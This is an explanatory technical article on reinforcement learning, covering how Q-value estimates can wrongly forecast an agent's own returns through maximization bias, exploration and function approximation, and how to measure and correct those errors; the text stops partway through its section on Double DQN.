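# Function approximation errors and the wrong beliefs agents form about their own policy

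## What a value estimate says about an agent's own behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents do this by estimating the value of each action available in each situation, meaning how much reward will follow if they take it. That reward depends partly on the world and partly on what the agent does next, so each estimate includes a prediction of the agent's own behaviour.

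The forecast can go wrong in several ways. Taking the largest of several noisy estimates can push it upwards, an error called maximization bias. The values may also depend on a combination of actions that the neural network cannot represent in a single policy, which is called delusional bias. The forecast can mislead even when every estimate is exactly what the algorithm is designed to learn, and this case is the easiest to work through by hand.

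### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward r and a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

The return is the sum of rewards from some point on, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and following a stated policy afterwards. In every state, the greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

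The value in that definition depends on the stated policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to check with a calculator. Each period, a maintenance manager sees whether a bus engine's mileage is low or high, then keeps or replaces the engine. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacement costs 0.5 and always gives a low-mileage engine next period. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to keep at low mileage and replace at high, and keeping a low-mileage engine is then worth about 5.34.

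Now suppose the manager never replaces an engine. A high-mileage engine then yields 0.2 per period forever, which comes to 2 after discounting, and every low-mileage engine eventually becomes a high-mileage one. For this manager, the same action in the same state is worth about 3.45. The engine is the same in both cases, so the entire difference of almost 1.9 comes from what the manager will do later.

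### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which goes back to Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989, estimates the values of the best policy from experience, without knowing the probabilities that govern the environment. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and lands in s′, the algorithm makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value on the left. The maximum is the largest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of all later rewards. The square bracket contains the target minus the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate.

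Suppose the bus manager's estimates are already right, and the manager keeps a low-mileage engine that then becomes a high-mileage one. Replacing it is now worth 4.31 and keeping it 4.08. The target uses the larger value, so it is 1 + 0.9 × 4.31, or 4.88. This is below the current estimate of 5.34, so the estimate drops a little. The other half of the time, the engine stays at low mileage and the target is 5.81, which is about as far above the estimate, so the two corrections cancel on average.

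But 4.31 is the value of replacing the engine, and the update uses it whether or not the manager actually replaces it. The maximum is a prediction that in s′ the agent will take whichever action now has the highest estimate. Q(s′, a′) came from an earlier update of the same form, so it includes the same kind of prediction about the state after s′, and so on for later states. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) point out in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* that the update implicitly assumes that the agent can achieve the maximum.

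That assumption is often harmless. If a table stores a separate value for every state-action pair, and the agent keeps trying all of them, Q-learning converges to the values of the optimal policy under standard conditions on the learning rate. The forecast is then correct if the agent acts greedily. Problems arise when the table is too large to store, or when the agent doesn't act greedily.

### Function approximators and the policy class

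Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ legal positions, too many to store a value for each in a table. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which reached expert-level play in the early 1990s, used a neural network instead. Rawat describes the network as taking 198 numbers that encode the board and passing them through 80 hidden units, giving it about 16,000 adjustable weights. Such a network is a function approximator, a formula with adjustable parameters that supplies values for states too numerous to list.

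Write θ for the parameters and Q(s, a; θ) for the value they produce. The update now has to change θ, because there is no longer an individual entry to correct. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, give the standard form:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The bracketed term is the same as before. The last factor is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises Q(s, a; θ) fastest. Since all states share the same parameters, a correction meant for one state also changes the estimates for others. This lets the agent make sensible estimates for states it has never visited, but it also lets an error in one state spread to others.

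Sharing parameters has a second effect that is easier to miss. Each setting of θ gives one set of Q-values and therefore one greedy policy. Collect the greedy policies for all possible settings and the result is the policy class, which Lu and colleagues define as

G(Θ) = { π : π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a; θ) in every state s, for some θ in Θ }

where Θ is the set of all parameter settings and argmax means "the action that gives the maximum". A policy in this set is realizable. With a table every policy is realizable, because nothing ties one entry to another. With an approximator, some are not.

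Part of an example from the same paper shows that even a simple approximator can prevent the greedy policy from choosing certain combinations of actions. This part has two states, s₂ and s₃, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The approximator is linear, and only one of its parameters, θ₁, matters in these states. It gives a₂ a value of 0.8θ₁ in s₂ and −θ₁ in s₃, and gives a₁ a value of zero in both. Ties aside, the greedy policy chooses a₂ in s₂ only when θ₁ is positive and in s₃ only when θ₁ is negative, so it can choose a₂ in either state but not in both.

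The problem may be rarer in real networks, which have far more parameters than this example, but Lu and colleagues point out that any approximator of fixed finite capacity, including a deep network with a fixed architecture, rules out some combination of action choices. The update takes its maximum separately at each next state, without checking whether the actions it picks in different states belong to one realizable policy.

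### Bootstrapping, old data and old networks

The target in the Q-learning update is itself partly an estimate, and moving one value estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo methods instead wait until the episode ends and use the actual return. This return is right on average but noisy, since it includes the randomness of every step. A bootstrapped target includes the randomness of only one step, but it inherits any error in the next estimate. The two also differ in that a Monte Carlo average reflects what the agent did, whereas a Q-learning target reflects what it would go on to do if it were greedy.

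That makes Q-learning an off-policy method, one that learns the value of one policy from data produced by another. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that produces its data. Off-policy learning lets an agent try things out, or reuse old experience, while still learning about the policy it is meant to end up with. Rawat notes that Q-learning can even use data from an agent that acts completely at random.

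Deep Q-learning, the version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, commonly trains on random draws from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′). DQN, the 2015 system that learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels, kept a million transitions in its buffer. Drawing at random breaks up runs of similar, successive moments of play. Much of the training data comes from earlier versions of the agent, so learning from a replay buffer is normally off-policy.

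A target network is an older copy of the value network, used to compute the training targets. In DQN, the copy was updated to match the current network every 10,000 steps and held fixed in between, so that the target did not shift with each correction. The maximum in the target therefore selects the action that an out-of-date greedy policy would take, so the target predicts the behaviour of an earlier version of the agent.

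### Walking along the cliff

An agent's value estimates can differ from the reward it will receive even without function approximation. This happens in cliff walking, a standard teaching example, where the values are stored in a table.

The usual grid has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. A step into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted. To keep exploring, the agent follows an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1. One time in ten it picks one of the four directions at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy action.

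The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down into the goal. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13, and Q-learning finds it. Once learning has settled, the highest Q-value at the start is −13, which is exactly the greedy policy's return.

The agent, however, is still exploring. On this route eleven cells border the cliff, counting the start, and in each of them a random step goes over the edge with probability 0.1 × ¼, or 2.5%. Over eleven cells, that means a fall in about a quarter of attempts. Allowing for the repeated attempts, the average return is about −50. Further learning will not close the gap between this return and the table's estimate of −13, because −13 is the correct value for following the route without exploration, which is what the table estimates.

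Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm that Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced in 1994, differs from Q-learning in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′, and the update uses its value instead of the maximum over actions. Sarsa is named after the terms in this update, s, a, r, s′ and a′. Sometimes a′ is a random step off the cliff, and the heavy penalty for it lowers the values of the cells beside the edge. Those values then reflect how dangerous the cells are for an agent that sometimes moves at random. As Rawat explains, Sarsa's estimates converge to the values of the ε-greedy policy, and the agent learns a safer path further from the edge.

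| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Next action in the target | the one with the highest Q-value | the one the agent takes |
| Policy whose value it learns | greedy | ε-greedy, exploration included |
| Route | along the edge | further from the edge |
| Accurate forecast for an agent that | stops exploring | carries on exploring |

Sarsa earns more reward than Q-learning during training, but its detour takes extra moves (a path along the top row takes 17), which would be wasted if the agent never slipped. If ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, Sarsa also converges to the optimal values.

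If ε stays fixed, the gap between the greedy policy and the exploring policy never closes. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) proves this for tasks where the value is the probability of reaching a target state and the agent cannot cycle forever. With probability one, the policy that is greedy with respect to Q-learning's estimates becomes optimal after some finite time and stays optimal, while the exploring policy that gathers the data remains a fixed distance short of the optimum. A researcher who compares Q-values with the rewards logged during training may therefore find a shortfall and blame the network, when exploration caused it. The comparison has to use returns from the greedy policy, because that is the policy the Q-values describe.

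### The sense of "belief"

For convenience, we can say that the cliff-walking agent believes it will earn −13. We use "belief" to mean an estimate that guides action and that an observer can check against what happens. The agent chooses its route using estimates like the −13, and anyone can run it and add up the rewards. We don't mean that the agent experiences anything or has a concept of itself, since its table has rows only for the cells of the grid.

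However, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) show in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that a Q-value does not, in general, contain enough information to identify the future it is based on. Their counterexample is a short chain of states in which two different routes both return 2, so an agent that values the starting state at 2 might be heading for either.

Their remedy is to store a "belief map" alongside each Q-value while the agent learns. The map lists how often the agent should expect to visit each state-action pair from there on, with later visits discounted. For Q-learning, the map's update copies the Q-learning update, including the choice of the greedy next action, so the map shows the future behaviour that the maximum in that update assumes. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, and both tables start at zero, then multiplying each expected visit count by its reward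 and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value.

Yau and colleagues compared two blackjack agents, each holding cards worth 7 against a dealer showing 5. One was well trained, while the other had learned from a small, fixed replay buffer. The second agent's belief map put too much weight on going bust after taking another card, and this false belief made it stop early. The map showed where the error lay, which the Q-value alone could not have done.

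The map and value match exactly for tables but not for deep networks, which start from random parameters, although the authors still found the maps informative there. Differences between a belief map and simulated play can come from faulty learning, but also from chance in the environment or from testing the agent in a different environment from the one in which it trained.

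## Measuring the gap between predicted and achieved return

A Q-value predicts a return, so the direct way to check it is to run the agent and measure the return it achieves. The code is short, but a wrong setting can produce a false gap or hide a real one. Computing the Bellman error requires no new runs, but the error can be zero even when the Q-values are badly wrong.

### Running the policy

The first step is to identify the policy whose return the estimates are meant to predict. This is the greedy policy for Q-learning and the exploring policy for Sarsa. Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020), in *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, point out that value iteration, which repeatedly applies a maximizing update like Q-learning's to every state, can produce values that don't correspond to any policy. Even then, the greedy policy is the one to run, because the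 agent will follow it if it acts on those values.

Next, run the policy through complete episodes, and at each step record the reward and the Q-value of the action taken. When an episode is over, compute the discounted return from each step, working backwards from the end:

G = r + γG′

Here r is the reward for the step and G′ is the return from the next step onwards, which is zero after the last step. The difference at each step is the recorded Q-value minus the return, so a positive difference means the Q-value was too high. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) averages these differences over every state-action pair in the completed episodes to get a single figure for overestimation.

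Suppose an agent crosses a slippery floor and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. It always starts in the same place, where its chosen action has a Q-value of 0.95. Here are four invented episodes:

| Episode | Rewards | Returns | Q-values | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 | 0.14, 0.10, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.00 |
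| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.98, 1.02 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.02 |

In the first episode the reward arrives on the third step, so the return from the start is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.81, and the forecast of 0.95 was 0.14 too high. In the third episode the agent slips and earns nothing. That failure alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because a Q-value is an average over lucky and unlucky outcomes. Over all eleven steps, the differences between forecast and return average 0.26.

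Treating the eleven differences as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.48, which is probably too narrow because the three largest differences all come from one slip. Waltz and Okhrin (2022) explain in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* that positive correlation between samples has much the same effect as having fewer of them. It is safer to average within each episode first and treat the four episode averages as the data. Their mean is 0.24, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.78. Unlike the first interval, this one includes zero, so four episodes can't settle whether the agent overestimates its return.

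Running more episodes narrows the interval for one trained network, but a claim about a training algorithm also needs several networks trained from different random seeds. Nagarajan and colleagues used five per game, and Rawat recommends at least ten. Looking at the differences state by state also helps, since overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others.

### What spoils the measurement

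Exploration, which caused the gap in cliff walking, is the easiest thing to leave on by mistake. Setting ε to zero turns it off, but the agent can then get stuck. In the Atari game Breakout, the player must press "fire" to relaunch the ball after losing a life, and a greedy agent that prefers another action at that point will wait until time runs out. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore kept ε at 0.001. They also kept the simulator's "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, because these are part of the environment the agent trained in.

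The achieved returns must use the same discount factor as training. An agent that earns 1 per step for 200 steps scores 200, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted return from the start is only about 87. A correct Q-value of 87 would look like a large underestimate if it were compared with the raw score.

Clipped rewards cause a similar mismatch. Atari agents commonly train on rewards cut to the range from −1 to 1, so an enemy worth 200 points counts as 1. The measurement has to clip rewards in the same way, and it then tests a forecast of clipped reward, which may be a poor guide to the score. (Clipping does allow one check without any rollout: with γ = 0.99 no return can exceed 100, so any higher estimate is wrong.)

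Episodes cut short by a time limit are harder to handle. The rewards after the cut are missing, so the returns come out too low and the agent appears to overestimate. Nagarajan and colleagues stopped games after 27,000 steps and filled in the missing part with the network's own estimate for the last state. The measured return then depends partly on the estimates being tested, but discounting kept this effect small. For more than 98% of the steps in a truncated episode, the weight on the final estimate was below 0.005. With a shorter limit, the last few hundred steps, where that estimate carries more weight, could make up much of the episode, and it would be better to leave them out of the average.

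A last mistake is to compare the estimate with the best possible return instead of the return the agent's own policy earns. Suppose the best policy earns 10, the agent's greedy policy earns 6 and the Q-value is 9. The Q-value overestimates the greedy policy's return by 3, but comparing it with the best return would make it look 1 too low.

### Measuring while the agent is still learning

Early work on deep Q-learning compared the estimates made during training with the returns of the final greedy policy. Waltz and Okhrin object that this requires waiting for training to finish. Instead, they pause training at intervals, run the current greedy policy, and compare its returns with its Q-values. The resulting curve shows when an error appears and whether it later shrinks.

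They also use a shortcut that needs no complete episodes. The agent plays 32 steps, and the network's estimate for the state it has reached replaces all later rewards. This takes little computation and works for tasks that never end, but it hides part of the error. If every Q-value is 1 too high and γ = 0.99, the estimate added at the end is also 1 too high, and after discounting, that error adds 0.99³², or about 0.72, to the return. The measured gap is then just over a quarter of the true one for the first of the 32 steps, and smaller for the later ones.

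### Errors that change the agent's choices

Adding 10 to every Q-value makes every forecast wrong but doesn't change any greedy choice. A much smaller error can do more harm if it changes the ranking of actions. In the bus-engine example, replacing a high-mileage engine is worth only 0.23 more than keeping it. A manager who overestimates the value of keeping it by 0.24 never replaces an engine, and the value of a high-mileage engine falls from 4.31 to 2.

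Ordinary rollouts can miss errors in how an agent ranks actions because they only test the actions it chooses. An evaluator can test the ranking by starting the agent repeatedly from the same state, forcing each possible first action over several runs, and letting the agent follow its policy from there. The average return for each first action shows which one is best. This requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state.

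There is a limit to how much a greedy agent can lose through errors in its values. Suppose no Q-value is more than e away from its value under the optimal policy. At worst, the agent overrates a bad action by e and underrates the best one by e, so a single choice costs at most 2e. If it pays that cost at every step, the discounted total is

2e / (1 − γ)

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* gives a guarantee of this kind, under which small errors cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a version for state values, with an extra factor of γ, and describes it as probably loose. For the uniform error of 10 with γ = 0.9, the formula allows a loss of 200, but the actual loss is zero. In the bus engine example, however, the loss can reach the limit. Overrating "keep" and underrating "replace" by 0.1155 each is just enough to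 make them tie at high mileage. If the manager then always keeps the engine, the loss there is 2.31, exactly what the formula allows. The e in the formula is the largest error over all states and actions, so the average gap from a set of rollouts cannot replace it.

### Why a small Bellman error proves little

The Bellman error of a Q-value is its distance from its own one-step target:

Bellman error = Q(s, a) − average of [ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

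The average is over the possible next states and the policy's actions there. Only the policy's true values have zero Bellman error everywhere, so the Bellman error is a tempting test of value estimates, especially since it doesn't require running the policy.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why the test fails. Write Δ for the value error, the difference between an estimate and the policy's true value. Subtracting the equation for the true values from the one above leaves

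Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γ × average of Δ(s′, a′)

If neighbouring estimates are wrong in the same direction, their errors largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, values that are all 100 too high have a Bellman error of only 1. Values that are randomly 1 too high or too low also have an average absolute Bellman error of about 1, though their errors are a hundred times smaller. When the average absolute Bellman error is 1 over the states the policy visits, the average value error can range from about 0.5 to 100.

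Missing data make the problem worse. Rawat demonstrates this with the bus engine in a March 2026 survey. The policy under test keeps the engine when mileage is low and replaces it when mileage is high, but the data contain no replacement at high mileage. Rawat sets the estimate for that missing state-action pair 10 too high, then solves for the other three estimates so that each matches its target exactly.

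| Mileage | Action | In the data | True value | Estimate | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | keep | yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 |
| low | replace | yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 |
| high | keep | yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 |
| high | replace | no | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 |

The Bellman error is zero on every observed pair, apart from rounding, while the value errors on those pairs range from 7.36 to 9.00. These errors enter through the target because keeping a low-mileage engine leads to high mileage half the time, and the target then includes the inflated value of replacing the engine. A rollout would quickly reveal the problem, since the manager would expect 13.53 from a low-mileage engine but earn 5.34 on average.

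These estimates still rank the actions correctly, but only by chance. Setting the missing estimate 10 too low also gives zero Bellman error on all three observed pairs. At high mileage, the estimated value is then −4.92 for keeping the engine and −5.69 for replacing it, so a greedy manager would never replace it.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots when they compared two ways of learning a fixed policy's values. Bellman residual minimization adjusts both the estimate and its target to bring them closer, while fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed and adjusts only the estimate. On a simulated humanoid with the noisiest data, Bellman residual minimization reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by only 10%. Fitted Q-evaluation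 also needs reasonable data. When Rawat's data covered 11 of the 4,795 state-action pairs in an economic model, the two methods had almost the same value error, although their Bellman errors differed by a factor of about 1,500.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when they looked at one algorithm at a time, on data collected by the policy being evaluated. Under those conditions, a falling Bellman error is weak evidence that the value estimates are improving. Bellman error is a bad way to choose between algorithms, or to judge values learned from another policy's data.

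Even measuring the Bellman error is difficult in a random environment, because a single recorded transition shows only one of the possible next states. The squared difference between the estimate and that one target includes the randomness of the outcome. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) therefore describes the average of these squares as a biased stand-in for the squared Bellman error. The bus manager's correct estimate for keeping a low-mileage engine misses each of its two possible targets by about 0.47, so its average squared difference is about 0.22 even though its Bellman error is zero. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the Bellman error cannot be determined from data without further assumptions.

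Sometimes nobody can run the policy, for instance when it recommends medical treatments. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) proposes a weaker test for such cases. The test groups states with similar predicted values and checks whether the average target in each group matches the prediction. If it doesn't, the method fits a correction that converts each original prediction into a new one, recomputes the targets and repeats. This can repair values that are systematically too high or too low, but it cannot assign different values to two states that started with the same prediction, and errors within a group can still cancel out. The method also needs data about the actions the policy would take, which the bus-engine data lack because they contain no replacement at high mileage.

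## Overestimation from taking the maximum of noisy estimates

When an agent's estimated returns are higher than the returns it gets in rollouts, the maximum in its training target is a likely cause. The Q-learning update uses the largest of several estimates, which is often the largest because its error happens to be positive.

Suppose a state has two actions, both worth exactly 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations, so it averages 0.5. This 0.5 overestimate is called maximization bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the same effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Anyone who picks the option with the best forecast should expect some disappointment, because that forecast was probably the highest partly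 by luck.

The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the example. The largest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, which is right on average. So the average of the largest estimate can't be below the best true value, and it is above that value whenever another action sometimes has a higher estimate than the best action.

### How large it is, and when learning fails

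Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the bias for n equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. The largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Stretching the range to run from −e to e turns this into

2e × n/(n + 1) − e = e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The Q-learning target multiplies the maximum by the discount factor, so each update overestimates by up to γe(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. The bias reaches this limit only when all the actions are equally good. If one action is better than the others by more than 2e, no error can change which estimate is largest, and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to the limit in robot navigation, because many small movements lead to equally good places, and near zero in board games, because few moves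 are good.

With five actions and e = 0.05, the bias before discounting is 0.05 × 4/6, or about 0.033. This can still mislead the agent, even though it is small next to a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The agent finds the goal by moving towards higher values, and the values of neighbouring states may differ by less than 0.033. The next table shows the effect of adding the full bias at every update along the best path.

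| Steps back from the goal | True value, γ = 0.95 | Estimate, γ = 0.95 | True value, γ = 0.98 | Estimate, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 1.013 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 1.025 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 1.037 |

The estimates are too high with γ = 0.95 but still rise towards the goal, whereas with γ = 0.98 they rise in the opposite direction, so a greedy agent has no reason to approach the goal. If c is the bias before discounting, the estimate one step back is γ(1 + c), which exceeds 1 when γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). This is Thrun and Schwartz's first theorem, and for c = 0.033 it predicts failure above a discount factor of about 0.968.

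The theorem assumes the worst bias at every step. A second analysis assumes that the agent overestimates only the first state and has already learned the rest of the path correctly. A low discount factor then causes problems too, because it makes neighbouring values almost equal far from the goal. With the same five actions and e = 0.05, only discount factors between about 0.88 and 0.93 work for a path of length 12, and none work for length 13. For any to work at length 60, e would have to be below 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

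They tested the prediction on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It had five actions and received 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for a collision. The best of the six approximators they tried, which predicted values from stored examples, learned the task at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98, the highest they tested. Two of the neural networks never did better than chance. Another often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no return in this task can exceed 1. The experiment broke several of the theory's assumptions, including that errors are uniform and independent, so it supports the general pattern more than the exact threshold.

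### From one state to the next

Bootstrapping lets a small bias build up. The inflated estimate for one state becomes part of the target for the state before it, where another maximum adds its own bias. If every state has the same bias c and the task never ends, the total excess b satisfies b = γ(b + c), which gives

b = γc / (1 − γ)

If the bias from one maximum is c = 0.033 and γ = 0.99, the excess is 3.3, almost a hundred times as large. The bias is larger in states where actions are close in value, so it also distorts the comparison between states.

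The bus engine shows both effects. At high mileage, replacing the engine is worth 4.310 and keeping it 4.079, a gap of 0.231. Rawat adds independent, normally distributed errors to both values and calculates how far the average maximum rises above 4.310. With two actions, a gap d and errors of standard deviation σ, the formula is

bias = θ φ(d/θ) − d Φ(−d/θ), where θ = σ√2

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula also gives the chance, Φ(−d/θ), that the worse action has the higher estimate.

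| Standard deviation of the errors | Maximization bias | Bias as a share of the gap | Chance that "keep" looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0030 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 0.0330 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.30 | 0.0782 | 34% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 0.1815 | 79% | 37% |

The maximization bias is measured against the value of the best action, but a greedy manager with these estimates doesn't always choose that action. When the standard deviation is 0.50, the manager keeps the engine 37% of the time, so the chosen action is worth only 4.224 on average, even if every later decision is perfect. The average forecast of 4.492 is 0.267 too high as a prediction of the manager's own results, a larger error than the maximization bias alone.

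The manager now makes one round of updates from these noisy values. Keeping a high-mileage engine leads back to high mileage, where the two actions are close in value and the bias is 0.1815. After discounting, this raises the estimated value of keeping by 0.163. Replacing the engine leads to low mileage, where the best action is worth over 1 more than the other, so the bias raises the estimated value of replacing by only 0.020. The average gap between the two actions therefore shrinks from 0.231 to 0.088. The update introduces an error that favours keeping the engine, although no single estimate had such an error.

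Taking the maximum can cause overestimation even when the errors aren't random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) shows that if a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This holds whatever produced the errors and however they are related. With five actions and a mean square of 0.01, the largest estimate is at least 0.05 too high.

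"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" illustrates this overestimation with ten actions that all have the same true value in each state. Each action's value is estimated by a polynomial fitted to the exact values at a different set of states. The polynomials disagree between those states, and the highest estimate is above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matches every sampled value but is less accurate elsewhere, which makes the overestimation worse. A larger network therefore won't necessarily remove the bias.

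Positive errors can also outlast negative ones. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, which both give zero reward and return to the same state. The learner updates the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.05. Both true values are 0, but the first estimate starts at −20 and the second at +1.

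Averaged over the random order of updates, the error of −20 disappears after about 70 steps, while the error of +1 has shrunk by only 3%. The second action has the higher value, so its own estimate appears in its target, and each update makes only a tenth of the usual correction. The first action's target also contains the second action's estimate, which quickly pulls the first action's estimate up from −20. Lee's general result compares upper limits on how long the two kinds of error can last, so positive errors don't necessarily last longer in every run. A greedy agent would also try the second action more often than this learner does and correct its estimate sooner.

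### More data, more actions, more agents

If the errors come from random rewards, more data reduces them, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, prove a lower limit on the bias for a choice among k equally good actions with normally distributed rewards. When the agent has tried each action about N times and the rewards have standard deviation σ, the bias before discounting is at least

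0.68 × σ √(log k) / √N

where log is the natural logarithm. Halving this limit takes four times as many samples of every action. Extra actions have a weaker effect, since going from 10 to 100 raises the limit by only about 40%. With ten actions, 100 samples each and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.10, and the exact bias is 0.15. More samples don't help in the same way with errors that come from a network too small or too rigid to fit the true values.

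Teams of agents have many more actions to compare. Four agents with ten actions each have 10,000 joint actions, and a shared Q-value may have to rank them all. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that if the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the bias for N agents with A actions each is at most σ√(2N log A). This limit grows with the square root of the number of agents, so it doubles from one agent to four. The actual bias may grow more slowly, because many team algorithms build the joint value from a separate value for each agent. Two joint actions that differ in only one agent's move then share much of their error.

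### Separating the choice from the score

Thrun and Schwartz suggested subtracting an estimate of the bias from each action's value, or training the approximator to predict low values where data are sparse. But to subtract the right amount, a designer has to know how noisy the estimates are and how close the actions' values are in every state. Later methods use a second set of estimates instead. They differ in how they choose the next action and where they get its value.

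| Method | Chooses the next action with | Takes its value from |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the Q-table | the same Q-table |
| Double Q-learning | one Q-table | a second Q-table |
| DQN | the target network | the same target network |
| Double DQN | the current network | the target network |
| Clipped double Q-learning | a separate policy network | the lower of two value networks |
| Deep Double Q-learning | the target copy of one Q-function | the target copy of a second Q-function |

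**Double Q-learning.** Hado van Hasselt introduced this method in 2010. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and picks one at random to update after each step. If it picks Q₁, the update is

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s′, a\*) − Q₁(s, a) ]

where a\* is the action with the highest value in Q₁ at s′. When it updates Q₂, the tables swap roles. Each transition trains only one table, which keeps their errors largely independent. In the example with errors of +1 and −1, Q₁ may favour an action because of a lucky error, but the error for that action in Q₂ is as likely to be negative as positive. The score therefore averages 0, the correct value.

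When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning underestimates the value of the best one on average. In the bus-engine example, if both tables have errors with a standard deviation of 0.50, the first table favours keeping the engine 37% of the time, and the second then gives an unbiased estimate of that worse action's value. The average estimate is 4.224, which is 0.086 below the value of replacing the engine but exactly the average value a manager would get by acting on the first table.

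Bootstrapping can make double Q-learning's underestimation much larger. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran Q-learning and double Q-learning on a task with one state, where every action gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the correct value is 0. After 10,000 updates with 20 actions, Q-learning's highest value averaged 24.64 and double Q-learning's averaged −27.37. With 80 actions, the averages were 39.60 and −53.48.

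The one-step calculation predicts no bias for double Q-learning here, since all the actions are equally good. But in a running agent, each table is used in the other's targets and both affect which actions get more data, so their errors don't stay independent of the choices. Li, Tan and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to shortlist K actions using one table and take the other table's maximum over that list. Setting K to 1 gives double Q-learning, and including every action brings back the positive bias. With 80 actions, K = 6 brought the estimate to −0.62. The right K varied with the number of actions, and it was easy to find only because the true value was known.

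**Double DQN.** Keeping two separate deep networks costs memory and computation, so van Hasselt and colleagues used the target network that DQN already had. With θ⁻ for the target network's parameters, the target becomes

r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

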